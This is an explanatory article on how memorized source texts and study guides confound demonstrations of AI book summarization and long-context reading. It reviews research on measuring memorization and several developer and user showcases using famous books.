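# Memorized source texts as a confound in demonstrations of long-form AI output

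## How a model can summarize a book without reading it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a novel when given its full text. AI companies and researchers often use such tasks to show how well a model handles long texts, and they usually choose a famous book. A model given the full text of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the plot will competently describe Elizabeth Bennet's dislike of Mr Darcy, the first proposal and the letter after it, Lydia's elopement with Wickham, and the two weddings at the end. But the model could also write a good summary if given only the title.

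Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models write detailed plot summaries of fifty well-known books, given only each book's title and author and no internet access. The same six models then graded all the summaries from 1 to 10 against human-written ones from the study-guide site SparkNotes. *Pride and Prejudice* scored highest, averaging 7.46, where a 7 means that the summary covers all the major events and characters but simplifies the subplots. The figure may be somewhat generous, since one of the graders, Mistral-7b, gave an average of 8.8 across all the summaries, whereas the two models that wrote the best summaries gave 5.4. However, several of the six models were small and all are now old, so a current model can probably do better.

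This was a closed-book test, in which the model answers questions about a text that is not in the prompt (the user's input). In an open-book test, the prompt includes the text. Recall means answering from what the model learned in training, and "reading" can be shorthand for answering from the text in the prompt.

### Where a model keeps a book

A model can get the contents of a novel from its training or from its context window. In training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of text, the training data. The weights retain a good deal of what was in those documents, although the model can't open the documents themselves. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, call these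 internal and external memory.

Context windows are measured in tokens, the units in which models process text. OpenAI puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, so *Pride and Prejudice*, at roughly 120,000 words, is about 160,000 tokens. The first generation of models had windows of a few thousand tokens and could hold no more than a chapter or two. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a window of one million tokens for every current Claude model, enough for six copies of the novel. A book's length is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and demonstrations with whole books are now easy to stage.

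The other limit is the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered a model's training data. For the current Claude models it is June 2026. A novel from 1813 and most of the two centuries of commentary on it predate every model's cutoff, so any model could have trained on both. Whether a recent book predates the cutoff depends on the model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so a novel published in 2024 was certainly new to Opus 3 but may well be familiar to Opus 4.7.

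### Wording, content and ready-made answers

"The model knows the book" can mean at least three things.

A model that can summarize a book without being given the text may have memorized it during training, which means the model can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. The usual test is to supply a passage from the original and check whether the model continues it correctly. *Memorization* (2025), a study of books from Project Gutenberg, supplied 500 tokens and compared the model's next 30 with the original.

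Memorization can also mean content knowledge, which covers a book's plot, characters and reception, whether or not the model can reproduce the wording. A model can acquire this knowledge without being trained on the book itself. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) searched the web for short strings of words from novels. For copyrighted novels, the sites that appeared most often included Goodreads and Amazon, where readers quote from books in reviews, and LitCharts, which publishes chapter-by-chapter study guides. Mistakes sometimes reveal such a source. Coronado-Blázquez told the models to ignore adaptations, but one model's summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* appeared to draw on the television series.

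A model can also learn about a book from published questions and answers. Course Hero and Quizlet, which host notes, quizzes and flashcards, were also high on the list that Chang and colleagues compiled. Many research datasets about books are public and include the correct answers. A model that has seen a question with its answer in training can give the answer without understanding the scene. This is an example of contamination, the presence in the training data of test material or of writing that gives away its answers. A study guide to *Pride and Prejudice* contaminates a summarization test about as much as the novel does, and perhaps more, because it is already a summary.

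A model may know a novel's plot well and still be unable to recite a page of it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which is knowledge, from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which is memorization. The plot of a famous novel appears in the training data in many phrasings, all of which support the same few facts, while an ordinary page from the middle appears only in copies of the book. Reciting the page also requires the model to reproduce every word in the right order, whereas it can retell the plot in different words.

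Experimental evidence suggests that the two kinds of learning depend on different conditions. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a model invent events, people and places, then write up the events both as structured lists of facts and as varied documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They trained other models on one format or the other, mixed with ordinary web text. The models trained on the lists soon memorized them almost word for word, but improved least on questions about the events. However, scores also rose, though a little less, on questions about events left out of training, so some of the improvement came from picking up the general style of the material rather than particular facts. Even so, the models trained on lists fairly clearly memorized wording without learning much from it, and the reverse is usual with a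 famous novel.

A model's failure to recite *Pride and Prejudice* would therefore be poor evidence that it had to read the book to summarize it.

### Recall as a confound

A confound is a factor, other than the one under study, that could explain the same result. If a school tests reading comprehension with a story that half the class has already seen as a film, the scores will partly reflect who saw the film.

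Memorization also confounds showcases, which are examples that a developer or author chooses to illustrate what a model can do, rather than scored evaluations. A showcase with a long book is meant to demonstrate reading, but a model can produce the same kind of output from recall, and a single good summary doesn't show which it did. Some developers have acknowledged this. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) notes that its sample summaries are of books in the training data of GPT-3, the model underlying its summarizer. Asking the model to set its knowledge aside doesn't help much either. Fu and colleagues did this in the prompt that accompanied the full text of each book, but a summary doesn't show whether the model complied.

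The size of the confound depends on the task, as two experiments by Chang and colleagues illustrate. In the first, GPT-4 guessed a book's year of first publication from a 250-word passage. A model can estimate the date from clues in the text, such as a mention of an airplane or the word "thee", but if it recognizes the passage as Austen, it can supply the date it has learned. GPT-4's guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorized least. In the second experiment, the model estimated how much time passes within a passage, which no encyclopedia records. The advantage for well-memorized books was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths. Summarizing a plot is much closer to the first task, because people describe the plots of famous books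 elsewhere.

### Why long answers are especially exposed

The confound exists for short answers as well, but it is worse for long ones because almost nobody can check them properly.

A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* is harder to grade than an answer to a factual question, such as what Mr Collins does for a living, because there are indefinitely many good summaries and no list of correct ones to compare with. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) observes that most evaluations of long answers count the words and phrases shared with a reference text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), automatic scores of this sort agree rather poorly with human judgment. Coronado-Blázquez's results show how badly automatic scores can mislead. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all six models nearly the same high score,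 close to 0.9 out of 1, although the graders found invented events and wrong endings in some of the summaries.

The alternative is a human judge, who has to know the book. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such judges are hard to find. Paying people to read long novels just to check summaries is too expensive. Plenty of people have already read famous books, but models have very likely seen those books, and summaries of them, in training. The researchers instead found 14 people who had recently read new novels for pleasure. One of them took about eleven hours to check five summaries of a book, at a cost of $40 per summary. The best automatic checker was unreliable at spotting false claims, even with the entire book in its context window. That was in early 2024, and current models may well be better at it. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization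 and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the models' summaries, which is not very surprising given the cost.

People who look at a showcase have typically read the book years ago or seen the film. They check for the events that everybody remembers, which study guides and reviews also retell most often, so the model is most likely to recall them correctly. For example, one closed-book summary in Coronado-Blázquez's study, of Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, covers Yossarian's efforts to get out of the war, Milo Minderbinder, the definition of the catch and the flight to Sweden. The grader gave it 7 out of 10, although it leaves out the death of Snowden, which is central to the novel. Many readers who don't have the book fresh in mind would miss the omission and conclude that the model had understood *Catch-22*.

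### Seen, used and needed

Disputes about demonstrations tend to conflate three claims: that the model had seen the text in training, that it used what it had seen, and that the result would have been worse without it. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Saying that a model has *seen* a book is a claim about its training data. Researchers can search that data if it is open. Otherwise, they can use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, or probe the model for stored wording. In one such probe, the name cloze of Chang and colleagues, a model must supply the one character name removed from a short passage. GPT-4 did this for 62% of their passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that passes such a probe was almost certainly trained on the text or long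 quotations from it, but one that fails may still have learned about the book from study guides. For a book as famous as *Pride and Prejudice*, it is hardly worth testing whether a model has seen the text, and the result would reveal little about how the model produced a summary.

Whether a model used its memory of a book depends on what happened when it produced a particular answer. Closed-book tests are only indirect evidence of this, because they show that the model could have relied on recall, not that it did so when the text was in the prompt. A better test is to alter the text. If the copy in the prompt has Elizabeth accept Darcy's first proposal, but the summary says she turns him down, that detail came from somewhere other than the prompt. Similarly, a reader can inspect a single output for details that the supplied text does not contain.

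Whether a model needed its memory of a book to summarize it depends on how well the same model would have summarized the same text had it never seen the book in training. A closed-book test can't show this, because it removes the text and leaves the memory. Fu and colleagues compared closed-book with open-book summaries of 25 classics and found the open-book ones more complete for most of the books, so the text contributed something. That doesn't show how good the open-book summaries would have been if the models had not already seen the books. Tests on books published after the training cutoff come closer to the right comparison, although a new novel may be easier or harder to summarize than an old one.

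The cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure is to control the training. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented multiple-choice tasks whose answers each depended on a private fact, taught half of the facts to one copy of a model and the other half to another copy, and compared the two on every task. Exposure raised accuracy from chance by 3 to 11 percentage points, which is good evidence that it can cause higher scores. The numbers may not carry over to books, though, because nobody could have worked out Singh's answers from the questions, so recall was the only way to beat chance. A model with the whole of *Pride and Prejudice* in its context window can also succeed by reading the text.

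There is also evidence that a model can see a test during training and gain almost nothing from it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) added test questions and their answers to the training data of BERT, an early language model. They then measured separately how well the model had stored the answers and how much better it did on the questions it had seen. In one configuration, the model had stored about 15% of the answers by their measure, but the gain on the test was under 1%. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that including five copies of a test set in the first stage of training gave no consistent advantage by the end of that stage, though an advantage of up to 4% could appear after the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Both studies used small models, and the tasks were classification, mathematics and programming.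 A famous novel differs because the training data may contain far more than five copies of it, as well as what people have written about it.

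## Which texts labs and papers have used as showcases

Between 2020 and 2024, Google, OpenAI, MosaicML and Anthropic all announced new abilities using texts that were certainly or very probably in their models' training data, including *Crime and Punishment*, *Romeo and Juliet*, *The Great Gatsby* (twice) and the transcript of the Apollo 11 mission. The companies differed considerably in what they told readers about this and in whether they checked for recall. There doesn't seem to be a systematic count of the texts developers use to showcase long-context models, so the share of showcases that rely on famous books is unknown.

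### Developers who disclosed the overlap

Kitaev and Kaiser (2020), in *Reformer*, a post on Google's research blog, presented a model that could take in up to a million words at once, when most could manage a few thousand. To show that the model could handle a whole book, Google put all of *Crime and Punishment* into it as a single training example. A standard model would need too much memory for this because it compares every word in its window with every other word, which takes 10 billion comparisons at each step for a text of 100,000 words. Reformer uses less memory because it sorts the words into groups of similar ones and compares each word only with those in its own group and the neighboring ones. It also recomputes intermediate results during training instead of storing them.

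The novel was also the model's only training text. It has 211,591 words, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AI language model Reformer can process the entirety of novels*, which would come to about 280,000 tokens at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. In the notebook that accompanies the post, also titled *Reformer*, Google's researchers split it into 513,812 tokens because the model's vocabulary had only 320 entries, mostly single letters and pairs of letters. They started the book at a different random point in the window each time so that the model wouldn't simply learn which token belongs at which position. The trained model continued the words "There was a time when" with phrases such as "he lister, remained a little in his property in a day".

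The demonstration for *Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) shows only that a novel fits into the computer's memory during training. Nobody asked the model anything about the book, so recall isn't a confound. *Reformer* doesn't use the novel in its scored tests, which cover an artificial copying task, Wikipedia text, small images and translation.

OpenAI's release of September 2021 was about summarizing books, so recall matters much more. It used a version of GPT-3 with a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the model never had a whole book in its prompt. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe the workaround in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarizes each one, then summarizes batches of those summaries, and so on until only one is left. For later sections, the prompt also includes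 as many of the earlier summaries as will fit, which gives the model some idea of the story so far.

*Romeo and Juliet* was one of the samples on OpenAI's website. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 totaling 692 words, and finally into one of 116 words. A model that had memorized the play could write an accurate 116-word summary without this process.

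OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that GPT-3 had trained on the sample books, which are all in the public domain. The footnote also says that the paper controls for this by evaluating summaries of books the model had never seen. Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads for that evaluation. It is sensible to use famous books as samples and new ones for evaluation, as long as readers notice the footnote.

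### A new book about familiar events

Wu and colleagues also chose a recent book, Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for the example at the front of their paper. It came out in November 2020, some months after GPT-3, and they conclude that the model had not seen it in training. That rules out memorized wording but not knowledge of the content, because journalists and encyclopedia editors had been writing about Obama's presidency for years. The best summary from their main model mentions the 2008 election, the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, all of which GPT-3 could probably have listed without the memoir.

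Other details are harder to explain this way. The same summary ends with Obama wondering whether the unity of effort behind the raid could extend to other areas of government. The summary from a weaker version of the model, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, abruptly introduces a woman named Laura who has aggressive breast cancer, then moves on to policy in the Middle East. The detail about Laura almost certainly came from the book, since a general account of Obama's career would be unlikely to include it. The example is therefore decent evidence that the models were using the text, but weaker evidence of how good their summaries would have been on a subject they knew nothing about. It is also a favorable example, since Wu and colleagues state that they printed the highest-rated of six summaries from the main model and of nine from the weaker one.

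OpenAI's results on BookSum, a public benchmark of books paired with human-written summaries, are more exposed to recall. BookSum extends an earlier collection whose summaries came from the study-guide publisher CliffsNotes, so GPT-3 may have trained on both the books and the reference summaries used for scoring. OpenAI's best model scored 43.2 on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference, against 39.5 for the best earlier system that wrote its own sentences. A model that had picked up the phrasing of study guides would have an advantage on this measure. A similar doubt applies to NarrativeQA, another benchmark in the paper, because its questions and answers come from Wikipedia summaries of books and films.

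Wu and colleagues concede that they "cannot rule out overlap" between BookSum and GPT-3's training data. But after inspecting the chains of summaries by hand, they believe the output mostly reflects the structure of the book rather than memorization. This argument has some merit, because a reader can trace each statement in a final summary through the lower-level summaries to a section of the book. If the model had added a plot point from memory, the trace should not lead to a supporting passage.

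However, the method catches only details that are not in the text. If the model recognizes a section of *Pride and Prejudice*, it could draw on its training on the novel to choose which details to include. Every statement in the summary would still have a source in the text, but the selection, which is much of the skill in summarizing, would come from recall. Wu and colleagues also state the result of their inspection as a belief and give no figures for it.

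I would argue that a mistake Wu and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper is better evidence in their favor. At one point in *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. They use this to illustrate what goes wrong when a model sees only a short section. It also suggests that the model wasn't relying on the plot as study guides tell it, because the novel's proposals are among its best-known scenes and this isn't one of them. Still, it is a single mistake, and GPT-3 may not have known the novel very well.

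### Famous texts without a disclosure

MosaicML, a company that sold tools for training models, released MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+ in May 2023. Other open models of the time could process at most 4,000 tokens, but MosaicML trained this one on 65,000-token passages and found that it could handle somewhat more. In a showcase on the model's page, *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023), MosaicML gave the model the full text of *The Great Gatsby* (67,873 tokens), followed by the word "EPILOGUE", and let it continue. According to the launch post, Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* (Databricks later bought MosaicML), the model processed the novel in about 20 seconds. The post describes the printed epilogue as one of several but doesn't explain how the company picked it.

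The epilogue is in the first person and sounds a little like Nick Carraway, the novel's narrator. He learns from a newspaper headline that Gatsby is dead, takes the last train to West Egg, and sorts through Gatsby's letters from 1918 and 1919. A few lines later, he has read that somebody saw Gatsby in New York. Hardly any of this fits the novel, in which Nick first meets Gatsby in 1922, lives next door to him, is there when the servants find his body, and arranges the funeral. The epilogue is poor evidence that the model read the book, even though the full text was in the prompt. It takes only a few names and a mood from *Gatsby*, which the model could have learned from a study guide. Current models would do far better, but an epilogue would still be a weak test because there is no correct one to compare it with.

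The model had probably seen the novel in training, although neither page mentions this. MosaicML tuned StoryWriter on fiction from Books3, a collection that includes *Gatsby*. Its compiler, Presser, describes it in *the_pile_books3* as 197,000 books in plain text. Books3 is no longer available because of reported copyright infringement. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) worked from its copy of *Gatsby* in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, when they measured how much of individual books various models had stored.

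MosaicML doesn't specify which books its fiction filter kept, so the filter may have removed *Gatsby*. But the base model had already trained on the books portion of RedPajama, an attempt to replicate the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models. Cooper and colleagues report that those LLaMA models trained on *Gatsby*. If the filter kept the novel, the tuning closely resembled the showcase task, since a single 65,000-token excerpt would cover nearly the whole book.

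Anthropic used the same novel in 2023 to advertise a larger context window, but it changed one line and asked the model to find the change. Recall of the original is therefore a much weaker explanation for the model's answer.

Google (2024) demonstrated Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token window by having the model find particular quotations in a PDF of the Apollo 11 transcript. The transcript is public, and its best-known lines appear in many books and articles. A model could therefore reproduce what the astronauts said without the PDF, though it would have more trouble locating a given line in the file from memory. Google's technical report on the model also put the whole of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* in the prompt, and the model identified a famous scene from a hand-drawn sketch and located it in the text. Recognizing the scene requires only knowledge of the story, which the musical and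 the films also provide, so locating it in the supplied copy is the more informative part of the task.

### A user's test with Harry Potter

Users also stage demonstrations. On February 5, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a user called ck_one posted one on Hacker News, in a thread about the release (HellsMaddy, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The first four Harry Potter books came to about 733,000 tokens and fit into the model's one-million-token window, but all seven would have needed about 1.75 million. ck_one asked Opus 4.6 for every spell in the four books and called the result "freaking impressive". By ck_one's count, the model found 49 of 50 "officially documented" spells, missing only Slugulus Eructo.

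Users objected within half an hour. One asked how to tell whether the answers came from the context or from memory, and reported that Opus 4.6 listed 130 spells with no books attached and web search off. ck_one replied that the model had missed some spells when prompted without the books, about 13 according to one comment and about 15 according to another. Another user pointed out that many websites list the spells, and someone else got 42 from memory. A user who told the model there were 50 spells to find got a list of exactly 50, though the model flagged several as doubtful.

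Taken at face value, ck_one's run without the books means the model could recall roughly 35 to 37 of the 50 spells and needed the books for 12 to 14 more. This probably overstates what the books contributed, because a model listing things from memory may stop at a reasonable length and leave out some that it knows. A user called Grimblewald also suggested that having the books in the prompt might make the model more likely to reproduce a full list of spells from the web. If so, a closed-book test would miss some of the recall that occurs in the open-book one.

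The spell that the model missed turned out not to be in the books. A user called zamadatix searched all seven and found neither "Slugulus" nor "Eructo". In the second book, Ron Weasley's wand backfires and he vomits slugs, but the text doesn't give the name of the spell, and a fan site cites a Lego video game for it. The model was therefore right to leave it out. It is tempting to conclude that the model must have been reading, since a model that was reciting a fan site's list would have included the name. But the closed-book list of 50 doesn't include Slugulus Eructo either, so its absence is weak evidence at best. (The user who posted that list didn't specify whether it came from Claude or ChatGPT.)

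The 49 successes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The answer key includes one name from a video game, so it may include others from outside the books, and ck_one's post doesn't list the spells the model found. The closed-book list contains *Immobulus*, which Hermione uses in the second film but not in the second book. If the open-book answer also contained it, that would be direct evidence of recall.

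Several users proposed better tests, such as replacing the spells with invented ones, adding a fifty-first spell, or using an unpublished manuscript. One replied that invented names might stand out and so be easier to find than the originals. Another worried that the thread would end up in the training data, which would spoil the test for later models.

### How often developers disclose or control

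The table covers ck_one's test and announcements from 2020 to 2026 in which developers presented long-context or book-length abilities and named the text they used. The cases come from a search for well-known examples, not a random sample, so they probably overrepresent famous books, and percentages based on them would mean little. Where a developer has said nothing about training, "probably" is based on how widely the text circulates. Chang and colleagues found that the books OpenAI's models had memorized most strongly included science fiction and fantasy, popular public-domain works and bestsellers.

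| Showcase | Text | In training? | Disclosed? | Control for recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitaev and Kaiser, 2020 | *Crime and Punishment* | Yes, as the only text | Yes, in the notebook | No, but no questions about the book |
| OpenAI, 2021 | Public-domain works, including *Romeo and Juliet* | Yes | Yes, in a footnote | Yes, separate scores on books from 2020 |
| MosaicML, 2023 | *The Great Gatsby* | Probably | No | No |
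| Anthropic, 2023 | *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed | Probably, except for the new line | No | Partly, through the change |
| Google, 2024 | Apollo 11 transcript | Probably | Not beside the example | None beside the example |
| ck_one (a user), 2026 | First four Harry Potter books | Probably the books, and almost certainly lists of spells | Conceded in replies | Yes, the same test without the books |

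Few of the developers disclosed the confound, and those that did mentioned it only in a notebook or a footnote. Only OpenAI scored its model on books that could not have been in the training data.

### Why developers choose famous books

Developers have good reasons to use famous books even when they aren't trying to make a model look better. The first is copyright, since a company can publish a public-domain text in full beside the model's output but generally can't do that with a recent novel. OpenAI relied on this for a web tool that lets readers trace a summary back to the original passages.

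Readers who already know the story can also check the output, at least roughly. Length can matter too. *The Great Gatsby* was slightly longer than the passages MosaicML had trained StoryWriter on, so it was a convenient way to show that the model could handle text longer than those passages.

An author who uses their own new book can avoid the copyright problem and still check the output, with less risk that the model is recalling the text. In *You Exist In The Long Context* (2024), Steven Johnson, who works on Google's NotebookLM, turned his latest history, *The Infernal Machine*, into an interactive adventure game by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the text and 400 words of instructions. He knows the book well enough to notice when the game departs from it. The book had come out earlier that year, so the model may not have trained on it. But it is a work of history, and as with Obama's memoir, a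 model could know about the events from other sources.

Other recent tests don't use a famous book. The newsletter company Every had early access to the million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4, and its *Vibe Check* (2025) describes hiding two movie scenes in a million tokens of text and asking the model to find them. The scenes may have been in the model's training data, but the places where Every hid them can't have been. Every also loaded its own codebase. A private codebase is a good choice because its owners can check the answers and outsiders have not written about it, but readers can't check the result themselves.

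The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* reports that Magic, a company that builds models for programming, tested its model with a 100-million-token context window using a method called HashHop. HashHop fills the window with random strings and has the model follow links from one to another. The strings are new, so the model can't have memorized them. But they have no plot or characters, so a high score shows that a model can find things in a long text, but not that it can understand a novel.

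These cases show that synthetic tests and private documents are practical, but they are too few to establish that developers in general have moved to them. Every, moreover, tests models rather than developing them. Famous books remain popular as a unit of length. The Decoder converts Magic's window into 750 novels, and Every equates a million tokens with the entire Harry Potter series, which ck_one counts as 1.75 million tokens.

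### What viewers conclude

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how showcases affect what viewers believe about a model. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing participants the same summary of *The Great Gatsby*, telling half of them that the model had trained on the novel, and asking both groups how well it would summarize a book it had never seen. If the two groups gave similar answers, disclosure in a footnote would be of little use even to people who read it.

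Press coverage gives some idea of what people take away from these showcases, although it isn't a measurement. Hypebeast based its headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Read an Entire Book*, on Anthropic's demonstration with an altered *Gatsby*. Finding one changed line does require the model to use the supplied text, but it is a much narrower skill than "reading a book" suggests. VentureBeat accurately wrote that Reformer could process entire novels, but the model produced garbled sentences, so a reader who took "process" to mean "understand" would have been badly misled.

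In the Hacker News thread, a user called vercaemert argued that the Harry Potter result was impressive even if the books and the lists of spells were in the training data, because doctoral students in the humanities spend years combing ancient sources in much the same way. Another user replied that nothing indicated the model had worked out the answer from the books in the prompt, and suggested altering the text to find out. Vercaemert agreed that this was "a good point".

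## How much of famous books models have stored

Most developers who showcased models with famous books did not report how much of those books the models had memorized. Researchers have since measured this for several hundred books. Some remove a name from a passage and check whether the model can supply it. Others give the model the start of a passage and calculate how likely it is to continue with the book's exact words. Both methods suggest that models have stored a few famous books in great detail and most books hardly at all.

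### The name cloze test

Chang and colleagues devised the name cloze as a form of membership inference for models whose training data is secret. Take this invented passage:

> The rain had stopped by the time ____ came back from the orchard with an apron full of apples. Nobody in the kitchen looked up. She set them on the table one by one and asked whether the letter had come.

The pronoun in the last sentence suggests that the missing name is a woman's, but Ruth, Anna and Margaret would all fit, so skill in English isn't enough to identify it. A model could supply the right name if it had stored the passage in training; otherwise it would have to guess. To keep out further clues, Chang and colleagues used only passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind.

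A program found the suitable passages in each book. The researchers excluded books with fewer than 100 and drew 100 at random from each of the rest. They told the model that it had seen the passage in training, showed it two solved examples, and required it to guess a name. A book's score is the percentage of the 100 names that the model got right.

One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%. BERT, an early language model, scored close to 0% on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then found that novel in BERT's training data, which is good evidence that the test can detect exposure to a book.

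In 2023, Chang and colleagues ran the test on 571 works of fiction from 1749 to 2020. The models they tested are now long out of date. GPT-4 scored highest on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (98%), followed by *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (76%), *The Scarlet Letter* (74%) and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (72%). It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and almost as much on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers, 2.6% on nominees for the Pulitzer Prize and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. GPT-3.5, the older model then behind ChatGPT, did much worse, scoring 13% on *Pride and Prejudice* compared with GPT-4's 62%.

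But a high score doesn't prove that a model has stored the wording. Alice is in nearly every scene of her book, so a model that recognizes Wonderland from a caterpillar smoking a hookah can answer "Alice" without having memorized the passage. When GPT-4 got a name wrong, it was more likely to offer one from a book it had memorized well than one from a book it had hardly memorized, which suggests that it fell back on familiar names.

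Researchers also disagree about how strongly a match of one name indicates memorization. *OWL* (2025), which reuses the test, treats a strong score as a likely sign of memorization because character names are hard to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, list the work of Chang and colleagues among studies whose matches are too short to distinguish memorization from ordinary prediction. Their example is OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages from after its cutoff, which it can't have memorized. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

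This is a good reason not to read much into a single correct name. It is a weaker objection to a score of 62% or 98% over 100 passages, when the same model averages about 2% on less famous novels. The score is best treated as a measure of how familiar a model is with a book, which doesn't separate knowledge of its wording from knowledge of its content.

### Why famous books score highest

To find out why GPT-4 did so much better on some books than on others, Chang and colleagues took a ten-word string from each of ten passages per book and counted exact matches on Google, on Bing and in two large collections of training text. Google returned an average of 2,590 results for a string from *Alice* and 279 for one from *Anne of Green Gables*. For books from before 1928, the counts closely tracked the name cloze scores, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 (1 would mean that both put the books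 in the same order). For later books, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.41.

Copies on the open web can't fully explain the scores. Google returned only 92 results per string for *The Hunger Games*, but GPT-4 scored 48% on it, not far below its 54% on *Anne of Green Gables*. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity is the underlying cause, since a widely read book is likely to have more copies in book collections, more quotations in articles and more of its text online. Comparing books inside and outside a known collection such as Books3 better isolates the effect of training on the full text.

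Both models also dated familiar books more accurately than unfamiliar ones, and the gap was even wider for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's average error was 3.3 years for the best-memorized tenth of the books and 29.8 years for the least-memorized tenth. It also declined to give a date more often for the least-memorized tenth (9% against 4%). Familiarity made no clear difference to GPT-4's estimates of how much time passes in a scene.

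Chang and colleagues concluded that a model's results on *Alice*, *Harry Potter* or *Pride and Prejudice* are a risky basis for predicting how it will do on other literature. Their warning was meant for literary scholars, but it applies equally to demonstrations of long-form AI output.

### Calculating how likely a model is to recite a passage

A long exact continuation is stronger evidence than a single name because each additional word makes a chance match less likely. Cooper and colleagues measured such continuations in open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly.

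A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything that comes before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose the prompt is "It is a truth universally" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. If the model gives "acknowledged" a probability of 0.99, "that" 0.9 and "a" 0.8, the probability of all three is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.71. In an unfamiliar sentence, the three words that actually come next might get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a product of 0.006.

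Differences in per-token probability compound over 50 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a 99% probability has a 61% chance of reciting the whole passage. At 90% per token the chance is about 0.5%, and at 50% it is about one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model's chance of reciting it was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They ran the real passage through the model once and read off the probability it gave to each actual next token, so they didn't have to generate thousands of continuations.

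Passages start every ten characters throughout a book, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the percentage of its text that falls in the second half of at least one memorized passage. High coverage doesn't mean the model can recite the book from start to finish, because each prompt supplies 50 tokens of the original.

The threshold seems strict enough to exclude text the models haven't memorized. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on Meta's Llama models with four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the threshold. The model gave every other passage a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent.

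### From nearly a whole book to nearly none

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They drew half of the books at random and picked the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized the most. Its coverage was 96% for the first Harry Potter novel, 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and under 0.4% for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. For most of the 200 books, coverage was under 2%. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, the model could produce almost all 304 pages, with minor differences in spelling and formatting.

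Training on a book isn't enough to make a model memorize it. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. The figures show the share of each book in passages that the model would reproduce in at least 1% of tries, a stricter standard than the 0.1% above.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
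| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Larger models usually store more, but Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B, so differences in training must also matter. MosaicML's StoryWriter had about 7 billion weights, so it may have stored little of *The Great Gatsby*'s wording, even if MosaicML trained it on the novel. It could still have stored well-known lines, since every Llama 1 model that Cooper and colleagues tried had memorized a quotation from *Gatsby*.

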